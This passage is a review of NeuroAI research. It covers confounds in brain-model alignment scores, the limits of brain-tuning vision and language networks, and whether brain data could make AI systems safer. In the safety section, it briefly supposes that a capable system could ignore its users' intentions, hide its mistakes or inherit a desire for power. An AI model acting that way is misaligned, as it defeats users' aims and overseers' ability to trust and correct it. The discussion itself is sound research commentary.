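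In *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters by reanalysing the three datasets behind *The neural architecture of language*, a 2021 study by Schrimpf and colleagues. Schrimpf and colleagues had found that GPT2-XL predicted brain activity best of 43 models, and that networks better at predicting the next word also predicted brain activity better. They took this as evidence that prediction shapes how people understand language.

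Hadidi and colleagues built a baseline that contains no linguistic information. It gives every sentence its own feature, then blurs the features within each passage so that those of neighbouring sentences overlap. With shuffled splits, this baseline predicted brain activity about as well as GPT2-XL, or better, in all three datasets.

With contiguous splits, the baseline scores zero because different passages share no features. GPT2-XL's score fell but stayed significantly above zero. Among networks that use context, the link between predicting the next word and predicting brain activity disappeared. In one dataset, the ranking of GPT2-XL's layers nearly reversed, with the early and late layers doing best on shuffled splits and the middle layers on contiguous ones.

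### Position and word rate

Even with contiguous splits, Hadidi and colleagues found that simple properties of the text explained most of the brain activity that GPT2-XL predicted. They used the position of each sentence or word and, in the fMRI data, the number of words in each sentence or scan. For the passages, they also used GloVe word vectors.

| Recordings | Share of GPT2-XL's prediction explained by the blurred baseline (shuffled) | Share explained by the simple properties (contiguous) |
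|---|---|---|
| fMRI, 10 people reading passages | over 80% | over 85% |
| ECoG, 5 people reading sentences | over 50% | over 80% |
| fMRI, 5 people listening to stories | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

For a GPT2-XL with random weights, position and word rate explained over 98 percent in every dataset. They are therefore a likely reason the untrained GPT-2 that Paris and Finn tested predicted so many voxels, though their study used different recordings.

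One reply is that the datasets are small, and noise hurts a model with thousands of features more than one with a handful. Another is that position may be a proxy for real language processing. In the ECoG data, activity at many electrodes rises through the sentence as its meaning builds up, so a signal that only counts words would predict it. Hadidi and colleagues also limit their conclusions to these three datasets. Of 28 studies they reviewed that used other recordings, only one used shuffled splits. Studies with longer stories often do find a link with next-word prediction.

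Parra (2026), in *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, found that correlations between language models and fMRI remain after reducing the number of dimensions and with new similarity measures. Neither check removes the effects of position or word rate. Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, applied a stricter set of checks, which none of the tested representations passed, and attributed the apparent matches to the factors controlled for. These results seem to cast more doubt on shared language processing as the explanation for the scores than on the scores themselves.

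### The dispute over EEG recorded in blocks

The same problem led to a long dispute in vision research. Spampinato and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Human Mind for Automated Visual Classification*, recorded EEG from six people looking at 2,000 photographs in 40 categories. A network identified the category from the EEG about 83 percent of the time, compared with 2.5 percent expected by chance. They then trained an image classifier to reproduce the features the network had extracted from the EEG.

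However, all 50 photographs of a category appeared one after another in a single block. Because the training and test photographs for each category came from the same block, a network could succeed by recognising when a photograph was shown.

Ren Li and colleagues (2020), in *The Perils and Pitfalls of Block Design for EEG Classification Experiments*, repeated the experiment with the categories mixed at random, and the classification failed. When they replaced the EEG features with random codes, the image classifier did at least as well.

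Palazzo, Spampinato and colleagues (2020) replied in *Correct block-design experiments mitigate temporal correlation bias in EEG classification* that the critics' sessions were too long, which made the drift worse than in the original experiment. Their reanalysis of the original recordings gave an accuracy of about 50 percent, lower than first reported but still far above chance. They also tried to classify the EEG from the blank-screen pauses between blocks and did little better than chance, which suggests that drift contributed little.

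The blank-screen test is reasonable evidence that drift isn't the whole explanation. It isn't conclusive, because a person's attention or posture may differ between a pause and a block. In the original recordings, category and time coincide completely, so no reanalysis can fully separate them. Separating them would require recording several blocks of each category at different times and holding out whole blocks for testing. Even if the EEG features do reflect the photographs, the result with random codes casts doubt on their benefit.

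### Optimising noise until it scores well

A score can also be high because the measure overlooks something important. Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, took recordings from five experiments with monkeys. For each set of recordings, they started with a same-sized table of random numbers and adjusted the numbers to raise one similarity score until it was close to 1. As the score rose, they tested how well a decoder could read task information from the numbers.

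In one experiment, monkeys watched coloured moving dots and judged either the colour or the motion, depending on a cue. A decoder could identify the required judgement from the neurons' activity, but it was less accurate on the optimised numbers, even when their CKA with the neurons was near 1. The same problem occurred with linear regression without a penalty or held-out data, and with ridge regression tested on held-out conditions at some penalty strengths.

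No single score counted as good for every measure and dataset. Cloos and colleagues noted the score at which the decoder had recovered 90 percent of the task information. For one set of recordings from prefrontal cortex, it ranged from below 0.5 to almost 1, depending on the measure. The Procrustes score at this threshold, where 1 is a perfect match, was about 0.5 for those recordings but more than 0.8 for the experiment above.

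They also derived how much a score falls when noise of equal variance replaces the activity along one principal direction. If that direction has variance λₖ, then approximately

CKA = 1 − λₖ² / Σ λᵢ²

Procrustes cosine = 1 − λₖ / Σ λᵢ

If a cloud of points has variances 8, 1 and 1 along three directions, removing the third direction lowers CKA only to 0.98 and the Procrustes cosine to 0.90. If the monkey's cue lay along that direction, the cue would be lost completely and CKA would still be 0.98.

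The optimised numbers captured the strongest direction first, so a high score did guarantee that this direction was captured. In the recordings that Cloos and colleagues tested, a high Procrustes score also ensured a high CKA, though not the reverse. Optimised noise is an extreme case, because a network that has learned a task is likely to represent the task information in order to perform it. The experiment therefore shows that a high score is possible without that information, but not how often this happens in trained networks.

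### Equal prediction, unequal control

Natural photographs can hide differences between models because features in the photographs are correlated. Suppose a neuron responds to the outline of a face, but an encoding model relies on the texture of hair and fur. If outline and texture have a correlation of 0.9 across the photographs, the model still explains 81 percent of the variance in the neuron's response. Changing only the texture would reveal the error, because the model's prediction would change but the neuron's response would not.

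Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025) made such pictures in *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*. They recorded from face-selective parts of macaque IT and fitted two encoding models to the responses to 800 photographs, one using an ordinary ResNet-50 and the other an adversarially trained version. At many sites, the two models predicted responses to new photographs almost equally well.

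For five reliable recording sites, the researchers then altered ten photographs in the direction that each model predicted would change the neural response. They made 11 versions of each photograph, with predicted responses ranging from weak to strong, and showed them to the monkey the next day. The average correlation between predicted and recorded responses was 0.86 for the robust network and 0.47 for the ordinary one. In a second monkey, the correlations were 0.71 and 0.31. The robust network seemed to rely on whole face contours, and the ordinary one more on local textures such as hair and fur.

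Wang (2025), in *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*, describes a larger stage of the project, with five macaques and ten networks. All the networks except AlexNet predicted responses to natural photographs about equally well, but the adversarially trained ones were consistently better at controlling the neurons. The Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026) reports that the target firing rates went far beyond neurons' normal range. The group's *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* (Wang, Prince and colleagues, 2026) develops a theory of why accurate prediction doesn't ensure control.

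Encoding models of human fMRI have a related weakness. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) gives examples in which an imperceptible change to a photograph drastically shifts the response a standard network predicts in face, place and body areas.

A model that has found the right features should predict whether a response will rise or fall when those features change, even in unnatural images like these, which no monkey has ever seen. The comparison is more open to the objection that each network was tested only on its own images, so the ordinary network may have had a harder test.

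### Stimuli on which models disagree

Showing the same images to both models avoids that objection. In the Zuckerman Institute's *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models* (2026), the neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte argues for "controversial" stimuli, which researchers design so that the models' predictions differ. His example is handwritten digits. People and models classify ordinary ones almost perfectly, so researchers create an ambiguous image that one model classifies as a 3 and another as a 7, then ask people what they see.

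Controversial digits can be much more efficient than ordinary ones for telling two models apart. If each model agrees with people on 99 of 100 ordinary digits, the models can differ from each other on at most two of them, whereas each of 100 controversial digits can help distinguish them.

Prince and colleagues also ran this test, using images that one network predicted would excite a neuron and the other predicted would suppress it. Only the robust network's predictions correlated positively with the recorded responses. This result is stronger evidence for the robust network than the first experiment's, but the method can only pick the better of the two candidates, and both could be wrong in ways the test would not reveal.

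Comparing several brain areas at once can also separate models that score equally on one area. *Only Brains Align with Brains* tests whether a network reproduces the pattern of similarities between brain areas. For instance, if V1 in one person is more similar to V2 than to IT in another person, a layer that stands for V1 should also be more similar to V2 than to IT. Networks that seemed equivalent in a single area differed sharply on this test.

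*Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* (2026) points out that two networks may make identical predictions for every image and still encode the information differently. A regression can draw on many units, so the study also limits how many the regression can use.

### Who did what to whom

Ordinary sentences have a similar problem to ordinary photographs. Two sentences with different meanings usually contain different words, so a model that ignores sentence structure can still tell them apart. Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki (2025), in *When word order matters*, wrote 108 sentences that separate differences in meaning from differences in wording. They started from sentences such as "the cameraman brought the equipment to the director" and changed them, for example by swapping the roles so that the director brings the equipment to the cameraman.

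Thirty people read each sentence four times in an fMRI scanner. Fodor and colleagues then used RSA to compare the brain responses with several models. Across all pairs of sentences, every model matched the language areas to some degree, and the differences were fairly small. They then looked only at the 918 pairs that shared most of their words:

| Model | Correlation with brain similarities | Correlation with people's ratings |
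|---|---|---|
| Average of the word vectors | −0.204 | 0.437 |
| Language models (average of five) | −0.045 | 0.639 |
| Graph of the sentence's meaning | 0.047 | 0.533 |
| Separate vector for each semantic role | 0.070 | 0.698 |

The language models treated sentences with swapped roles as too similar. The models that explicitly encode who did what performed better. Fodor and colleagues had correctly predicted how the word average, the language models and the role vectors would rank, but they made no prediction for the graph.

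However, the brain correlations are all small, and people's separate ratings of sentence similarity had a correlation close to zero with the brain data, which Fodor and colleagues call surprising. This suggests that fMRI similarities are a poor guide to what people take sentences to mean, so a language model's low correlation with brain data is weaker evidence that it differs from people than a low correlation with their ratings would be. Pairs of long sentences also evoked similar brain activity regardless of their meaning, although the main results changed little after accounting for this.

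Fodor and colleagues caution that their study doesn't show that language models fail to understand who did what. When they asked GPT-4 to rate the sentence pairs, its ratings had a correlation of 0.838 with people's, higher than that of any model in the table. The best model in the table uses GPT-4 to identify the roles. So language models have the information, but it has little influence on the distances between their sentence vectors, like the faint colour unit in the disc example. An encoding model could amplify the information and so miss how little it affects those distances.

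### As close as one brain is to another

Without a standard for how high a score should be, it is hard to say when a model has succeeded. Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, propose that a model should match brains as closely as brains match each other. For a chosen measure, the test works as follows:

1. Compute the distance between every pair of brains.
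2. Compute the distance between the model and each brain.
3. Correct both sets for noise in the recordings.
4. Test whether the two sets could come from the same distribution.

The model passes if the test finds no significant difference and the model's distances are not systematically larger. A model of a whole organism must also match the organism's behaviour.

The brain-to-brain standard is easier to reach than the usual noise ceiling, which a model reaches only by predicting everything repeatable in one brain, including its quirks. Feather and colleagues estimate that the best models already reach about 90 percent of the brain-to-brain level on common benchmarks for macaque IT and human visual fMRI. They conclude that the field needs harder benchmarks more than small gains on these. In the monkey dorsomedial frontal cortex, models remain far below the brain-to-brain level.

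The main weakness is that a model can pass because there is too little data to reject it. Many monkey datasets have only two or three animals. Two monkeys give one brain-to-brain distance and two model-to-brain distances. Even if both model-to-brain distances are larger, a rank test could never reject the model, because the brain-to-brain distance would be the smallest of the three by chance one time in three.

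Whether a network passes also depends on the measure and the stimuli. Two networks that tie on natural photographs could both pass with ridge regression, although only one can be used to control the neurons. Feather and colleagues allow for this by treating each measure as a separate test and recommending the strictest mapping that suits the question. Testing on controversial images would make the test harder, and measuring reverse predictivity would also check for features in the network that the brain lacks.

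### Why prediction is still worth testing

A model that shares the brain's computation should predict the brain's responses, so a low score is informative even if a high one isn't. Suppose one network in five shares some computation with the brain, and 95 percent of those networks score well, as do 80 percent of the others. A high score then raises the probability of a shared computation only from 20 to 23 percent, while a low score reduces it to 6 percent. This assumes that the mapping from model to brain is adequate, since a linear regression can miss a real match.

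Accurate prediction is also enough for some purposes. *Only Brains Align with Brains* distinguishes a model that serves as a tool from one that explains how visual cortex computes. A surgeon or an engineer who needs to predict how a brain area will respond to ordinary photographs can use a model that predicts accurately but computes differently from the brain, as long as they use it only for such photographs.

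*When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) offers a more ambitious defence, suggesting that brain alignment is necessary for linguistic competence. The researchers trained language models to predict brain activity poorly while still modelling the same text well. The models became worse at linguistic tasks, especially those involving meaning and grammar. This suggests that brain-predictive information is useful, but information about word meanings would help with both brain prediction and language tasks. Removing it would therefore harm both, even if the brain and the network used it in quite different ways.

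### Training on a score that can mislead

Training a network on a score optimizes that score much more strongly than picking the best network from a ranking, because every update moves the weights towards whatever raises it. The experiment by Cloos and colleagues is an extreme case of such training, and it suggests judging a trained network by a different measure from the one in its loss. With a CKA loss in particular, the weaker directions may not improve until training is almost finished, even if the task depends on them.

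Confounds can enter the network too, but only if they can be inferred from its input. BrainWavLM hears two seconds of speech at a time, so it can't learn how far into a story it is, but it could learn how fast the speaker is talking. A text network that reads whole passages could learn both. Holding out whole stories, as Vattikonda and colleagues did, keeps the drift from inflating the test score, but word rate can still inflate it because it predicts activity in new stories as well. Researchers could check for this by measuring how much of the improvement remains after accounting for word rate and position.

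For vision, the neural control experiment would be a good test of brain-trained networks. If training on IT recordings teaches a network the features that IT neurons use, the network should control those neurons better than an otherwise identical network trained without them. The comparison should also include an adversarially trained network, since the robust networks in the Kempner project controlled neurons better without training on any brain data.

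## How do the effects grow with more brain data, and could they matter for AI safety?

Brain recordings are scarce, so a small gain from training on them might only mean there was too little data. In *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf tested this by varying the amount of data. They used more than 600 vision networks and eight sets of recordings, made with electrodes in monkeys and with fMRI, EEG and MEG in people. Their score is the correlation between predicted and recorded responses, adjusted so that 1 is the noise ceiling.

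### Ordinary training reaches a plateau

Before using any brain data in training, they asked how far ordinary training could go. The networks had up to 304 million weights and had learned from between 565 and 1.4 million photographs. For each set of recordings, they fitted the curve

S = E − A(X + c)^(−b)

where S is the score, X is the number of photographs, weights or computing steps, and E is the level that the score approaches as X grows. The other letters are fitted constants.

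The scores rose with all three quantities but levelled off for every set of recordings. Extra photographs helped more than extra weights. Twelve other networks that were not used to fit the curves, some trained on about two billion images, followed them too. *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (Gokce and Schrimpf, 2024) had earlier found that the match with neurons levelled off while the match with behaviour kept improving.

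A network's design mattered most when the network had trained on few photographs. CORnet-S, whose design imitates the visual system, scored well after very little training. Vision Transformers, which have fewer built-in assumptions about images, started far behind but could overtake it after more training. An inductive bias makes up for missing data, so it helps less as the amount of data grows.

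### Brain-tuning gains grow with data but stay small

Gokce and colleagues then trained networks on brain responses and labelled photographs together, using six of the eight datasets, one at a time. Most of these experiments used ViT-S, a small Vision Transformer. With five of the datasets, the score kept rising as they added brain data, with no clear sign of levelling off. The sixth, a noisy EEG dataset, slightly lowered the score.

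Even with all the data, the gains were small. ViT-S went from 0.529 to 0.535 on average, closing about 1 percent of the gap to the noise ceiling, while its accuracy at naming objects fell from 78.3 to 76.9 percent. A larger version, ViT-L, improved from 0.539 to 0.547 and also lost accuracy. Because the gains had not plateaued, current datasets are too small to reveal the limit, which may still be low.

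Training on the same data for five times as long, with updates 50 times as large, lowered the average score by 0.058, almost ten times as much as the best setting had raised it.

The gains did carry over to other recordings:

| Recordings used for the test | Average gain |
|---|---|
| The dataset used for brain-tuning | 0.0112 |
| Another dataset with the same recording method | 0.0058 |
| A dataset with a different recording method | 0.0049 |

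Nearly half of the gain remained when the recording method changed, so the network was learning more than the quirks of one scanner or set of electrodes.

Data from later visual areas helped more than data from early ones, perhaps because later areas carry information useful across more datasets. But Gokce and colleagues also applied the loss for later areas to deeper layers, which left fewer layers that could undo the change. Applying each area's loss to the same layer would help separate these explanations.

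The effect also depended on the type of network. ViT-S usually gained the most, while two convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-S, gained little and sometimes got worse. Convolutional networks have stronger built-in assumptions about images, which may limit the effect of brain data.

In a control experiment, Gokce and colleagues paired the brain responses with the wrong photographs. The scores dropped substantially, even on datasets not used for tuning. The gains therefore depend on the correct pairing, although some of the drop may have come from the wrong targets harming the models. Ying and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Guo and colleagues in which shuffled targets sometimes reproduced much of the benefit reported for brain data.

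Low-rank updates (LoRA) gave a smaller average gain than updating all the weights (0.0042 against 0.0059), but the noisy EEG dataset accounts for the whole difference. The averages imply that LoRA was ahead by about 0.0003 on the other five datasets, so LoRA's small number of trainable weights doesn't seem to limit the gains.

Much larger networks can gain more. Ying and colleagues used LoRA to train nine networks that take in video, sound and text, with 4.7 to 104 billion weights, to predict brain activity. The correlation with fMRI responses to films and television rose in all nine, by 0.032 to 0.066. The improvement also carried over to people scanned at another site while watching different films. These gains in predicting brain activity could occur without any improvement on other tasks.

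### Why more data can raise the score without changing the network

Brain data can also improve a score without brain-tuning. Gokce and colleagues froze the networks and trained the encoding model on more pairs of pictures and brain responses. The score rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of pairs, so each doubling added about the same amount. Adding pairs had a larger effect than either ordinary training or brain-tuning.

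The network's activity stays the same in this experiment, but the readout gets better at using it as the data grows. A ridge readout needs many more examples to use a weak direction, like the faint colour unit in the disc example, than a strong one. A real layer has many directions of different strengths, so with more data the readout can gradually use the weaker ones.

Two networks' scores are therefore comparable only if their readouts had similar amounts of data. Some of the gain from brain-tuning may also come from strengthening weak directions that a better readout could have used without brain-tuning. The results of Ying and colleagues fit this explanation. Brain-tuning raised the correlation from 0.291 to 0.326 with a linear readout, but only from 0.312 to 0.331 with a more flexible one.

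A better readout can raise the score more than brain-tuning does. On one large fMRI dataset, Gokce and colleagues raised the score by 0.031, from 0.693 to 0.724, by replacing separate linear readouts with one that shares most of its weights between people. Brain-tuning ViT-S raised the score on the same dataset by only about 0.007.

### More accurate networks can be worse models of the brain

Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) argue in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* that ordinary progress in AI has stopped making vision networks more brain-like. If so, researchers can't get more brain-like vision networks just by waiting for better ones. In the public Brain-Score results, networks predicted neurons in the inferior temporal (IT) cortex better as their accuracy on ImageNet rose to about 70 percent, where the best networks explained about half of the variance.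 Above about 70 percent, the best scores fell as accuracy rose.

They found the same reversal in recordings from monkeys looking at different parts of natural images. Of the hundreds of networks they tested, 111 named objects about as accurately as people, and four did better. One of those four, EVA-02 (2023), matched IT no better than MobileNetV3 (2019). Neither size, design nor training data explained which of the more accurate networks matched IT better.

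A third comparison suggests a reason. People marked the parts of photographs that they considered important for recognising the object, and Linsley and colleagues compared these with the pixels that most influenced each network's decision. Agreement peaked with an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and dropped sharply in more accurate networks, which often relied on things that people considered less important, such as backgrounds and watermarks. When networks were trained to use the same parts of the image as people, their match with IT improved, although the training used human judgements and no brain recordings.

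Gokce and colleagues found that scores levelled off rather than declined. Among their ImageNet-trained networks with at least 40 percent accuracy, the more accurate ones still tended to have higher scores (r = 0.67). The two findings may be compatible, since a rise between 40 and 70 percent accuracy could outweigh a fall above 70 percent. Gokce and colleagues also averaged over many brain areas and recording methods, while Linsley and colleagues focused on IT and followed the best-scoring networks at each level of accuracy. Either way, improving object recognition in vision networks no longer seems to make them much more like the brain.

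### Why brain data might make AI safer

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) starts from the observation that humans are the only known agents with general intelligence. People usually cope with unfamiliar situations, explore the world safely, work out what others mean and cooperate. If these abilities depend on how the brain represents and processes information, copying the right parts of the brain might give AI systems the same abilities.

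The simplest version of the argument is that a system that represents the world as people do should be more robust, making fewer strange mistakes when its input is unusual or when someone tries to fool it. It should also misread fewer instructions, since it is less likely to lack a concept that the person giving them took for granted.

A more ambitious version would use brain data to shape how a system reaches its decisions. A network trained only to imitate people's answers can learn a shortcut that gives the right answers in training and fails elsewhere. Brain activity reflects some of the steps that lead to an answer, so training on it might teach the network to reach answers in a similar way. Mineault and colleagues call this brain-informed process supervision. They expect it to be most useful when people find it hard to label the right answer, as with moral judgements, or to explain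 what they did, as when a driver avoids an accident.

They tested the robustness argument in a simulation, using an adversarially trained network in place of the brain. Student networks learned a classification task from this teacher's labels. Some also had to match the similarities between inputs in the teacher's layers, using only unaltered inputs. On the smallest training set, the students' accuracy under attack was:

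| Training | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Labels only | 45 percent |
| Labels and the teacher's similarities | 62 percent |
| Adversarial training | 68 percent |

Matching the teacher therefore gave about three quarters of the benefit of adversarial training. Combining the two improved on adversarial training alone by at most one percentage point, and about twice as much computation could have given the same gain.

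This is a best case for brain data, because the teacher was known to be robust and its activity was free of noise. In a similar simulation with photographs, adding noise to the teacher's activity shrank the benefit and eventually eliminated it. With real recordings from mice, Li and colleagues closed only about 3 percent of the gap between ordinary and adversarial training, though they used a different task and measure. Mineault and colleagues conclude that there is "a rather narrow direct path" from neural data to robustness. They are more optimistic that studying how the brain achieves robustness will lead to better algorithms.

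### How much data would it take?

One way to avoid the noise is to fit a digital twin to the recordings and train on its predictions. Mineault and colleagues combined results from ten studies to estimate how long a neuron must be recorded for a digital twin to explain 80 percent of the neuron's explainable variance. The estimates were 3 hours for macaque V1, 8 hours for mouse V1 and 26 hours for macaque V4. The macaque V1 recording could fit in a single session, but the V4 recording would take several days.

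They call these estimates a best case, because most of the studies tested the models on natural images similar to the training images. A twin that predicts ordinary photographs well could still be wrong about adversarial ones, which matter most for robustness.

The estimates also describe how quickly a model learns to predict a single neuron. An AI developer would want the part of the model that all the neurons share, which needs far more data. In recordings from mouse V1, the fitted rate of improvement was 0.15 for the shared part and 1.13 for the readouts of single neurons. Pooling data across animals helps. Mineault and colleagues cite a model whose shared part was trained on eight other mice. With 16 minutes of recording from a new mouse, it did as well as a model trained on 76 minutes from that mouse alone.

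The number of neurons that researchers can record at once doubles about every 5.2 years with electrodes and every 1.6 years with imaging. At those rates, a tenfold increase takes about 17 years with electrodes and 5 with imaging. This pace is a serious limitation if each doubling of the data brings only the same small gain.

For human recordings, Mineault and colleagues suggest recording each person for at least tens of hours, and ideally hundreds. Behavioural data is an alternative that is much cheaper to collect. They cite an estimate that many kinds of human behaviour convey at most about 10 bits per second. The best rates they found for reading information from the brain were about 7 bits per second with fMRI and 13 with electrodes, not counting methods that rely on flickering stimuli. Brain data is therefore most worth collecting where it contains information that behaviour doesn't reveal.

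### Objections to the safety argument

The measured effects are small. In the largest vision networks that Gokce and colleagues tuned, the match with the brain rose by less than 0.01 and accuracy fell. Some experiments have found larger gains in robustness, but most studies compare brain-trained networks with ordinary ones. Mineault and colleagues point out that the relevant comparison for safety is with the best existing defences.

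Most of the evidence also comes from small networks that recognise images or speech, while Mineault and colleagues are mainly concerned with future systems that plan and act. Gokce and colleagues used only still pictures. Ying and colleagues have shown that brain-tuning works on networks with up to 104 billion weights, which weakens the objection that the networks are too small. But predicting the brain activity of someone watching television is still very different from testing whether a network behaves safely.

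In 2024, Mineault and colleagues knew of no clear demonstration that brain data had made a model safer. They cite an attempt to tune language models on fMRI from people making moral decisions, which did not help, possibly because of too little data. More recently, Xiao and colleagues used fMRI to improve a network's deductive reasoning, and Chen and colleagues used it to improve a network's generalisation to new visual categories. Both abilities could be useful in a safe system, but a network with both could still ignore what its users intended or hide its mistakes.

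Human brains are not a reliable model of good behaviour. Mineault and colleagues acknowledge that people wage war, favour their own group and are easy to manipulate, so they propose copying only selected properties, such as robust perception and the ability to cooperate. This seems feasible for vision, where researchers can choose the brain area and test the result. It is harder for moral judgement, because a recording of someone's brain as they make a decision reflects their prejudices as well as their good sense. Separating the two requires a standard of good judgement from outside the recording.

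The most basic problem is that resembling a brain doesn't give a system good aims. Better recognition of pedestrians in fog makes a delivery robot safer if it is designed to avoid them, but it would help a robot designed to chase people just as much. Mineault and colleagues note that even a simulation of an entire person might inherit aggression or a desire for power. The current evidence that brain data could help make perception robust is much stronger than the evidence that it could give AI systems human values.

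### The debate over models that predict brain responses

The supply of brain data and models trained on it may soon grow quickly. According to The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026), several teams are investing tens of millions of dollars in foundation models of the brain, large networks trained on vast amounts of brain data. Meta, Stanford University and Neuralink each released or began building such models in 2026. If these models predict brain responses accurately, they could supply training targets for other networks, as smaller predictors already do.

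On 11 November 2026, *The Journal of Neuroscience* published a debate between Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault about whether a model that predicts brain activity also helps explain how the brain works, and whether an explanation has to include the body.

*Platonic Representations in visual cortex* (Mineault, 2026) presents the view that if capable networks tend to converge on the same representations, as the Platonic representation hypothesis holds, we should expect them to match the brain. The differences between networks and brains are then the interesting part, because they may show what is special about the brain. On this view, a model that predicts brain activity well is useful partly because it makes the remaining differences easier to find.

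Mineault lists several such differences. For the past ten years, networks have explained only about half of the variance in IT, and larger training sets show no sign of closing the gap. Networks also have many features that IT activity can't predict. Reverse predictivity, which measures how well IT activity predicts a network's features, is higher in adversarially trained networks. This suggests that some of the unpredictable features are the brittle ones that make ordinary networks easy to fool. If so, removing them could make a network both more brain-like and more robust. This would need testing, because the spectral-steering experiment raised reverse predictivity but made the network worse at predicting IT.

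The Transmitter's *Why neural foundation models work* makes a more optimistic case for prediction. It argues that groups of neurons produce collective patterns of activity that are much the same in different individuals. A model trained on many individuals can find these patterns even though each recording samples different neurons, and researchers can then study the patterns.

The opposing case is that a model can predict a brain response without showing how the brain produces that response or what the response is for. The Transmitter's *Breaking the jar* argues that brains evolved together with bodies, and that neuroscientists often neglect this when they study one part of the brain. A model of visual cortex fitted to photographs, for example, leaves out how an animal moves its eyes to get a better view and how it uses what it sees.

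This also matters for the safety argument, because safe exploration depends on connecting perception with action, and recordings of people lying still and looking at photographs contain little about that connection. Mineault and colleagues' 2024 proposals include joint models of the brain and body, trained on both neural activity and behaviour, so the two sides may agree that modelling the body is useful even if they disagree about whether it is necessary. Comparing a network trained on recordings of people making choices with one trained on recordings of people only watching would help show how much the difference matters for AI.
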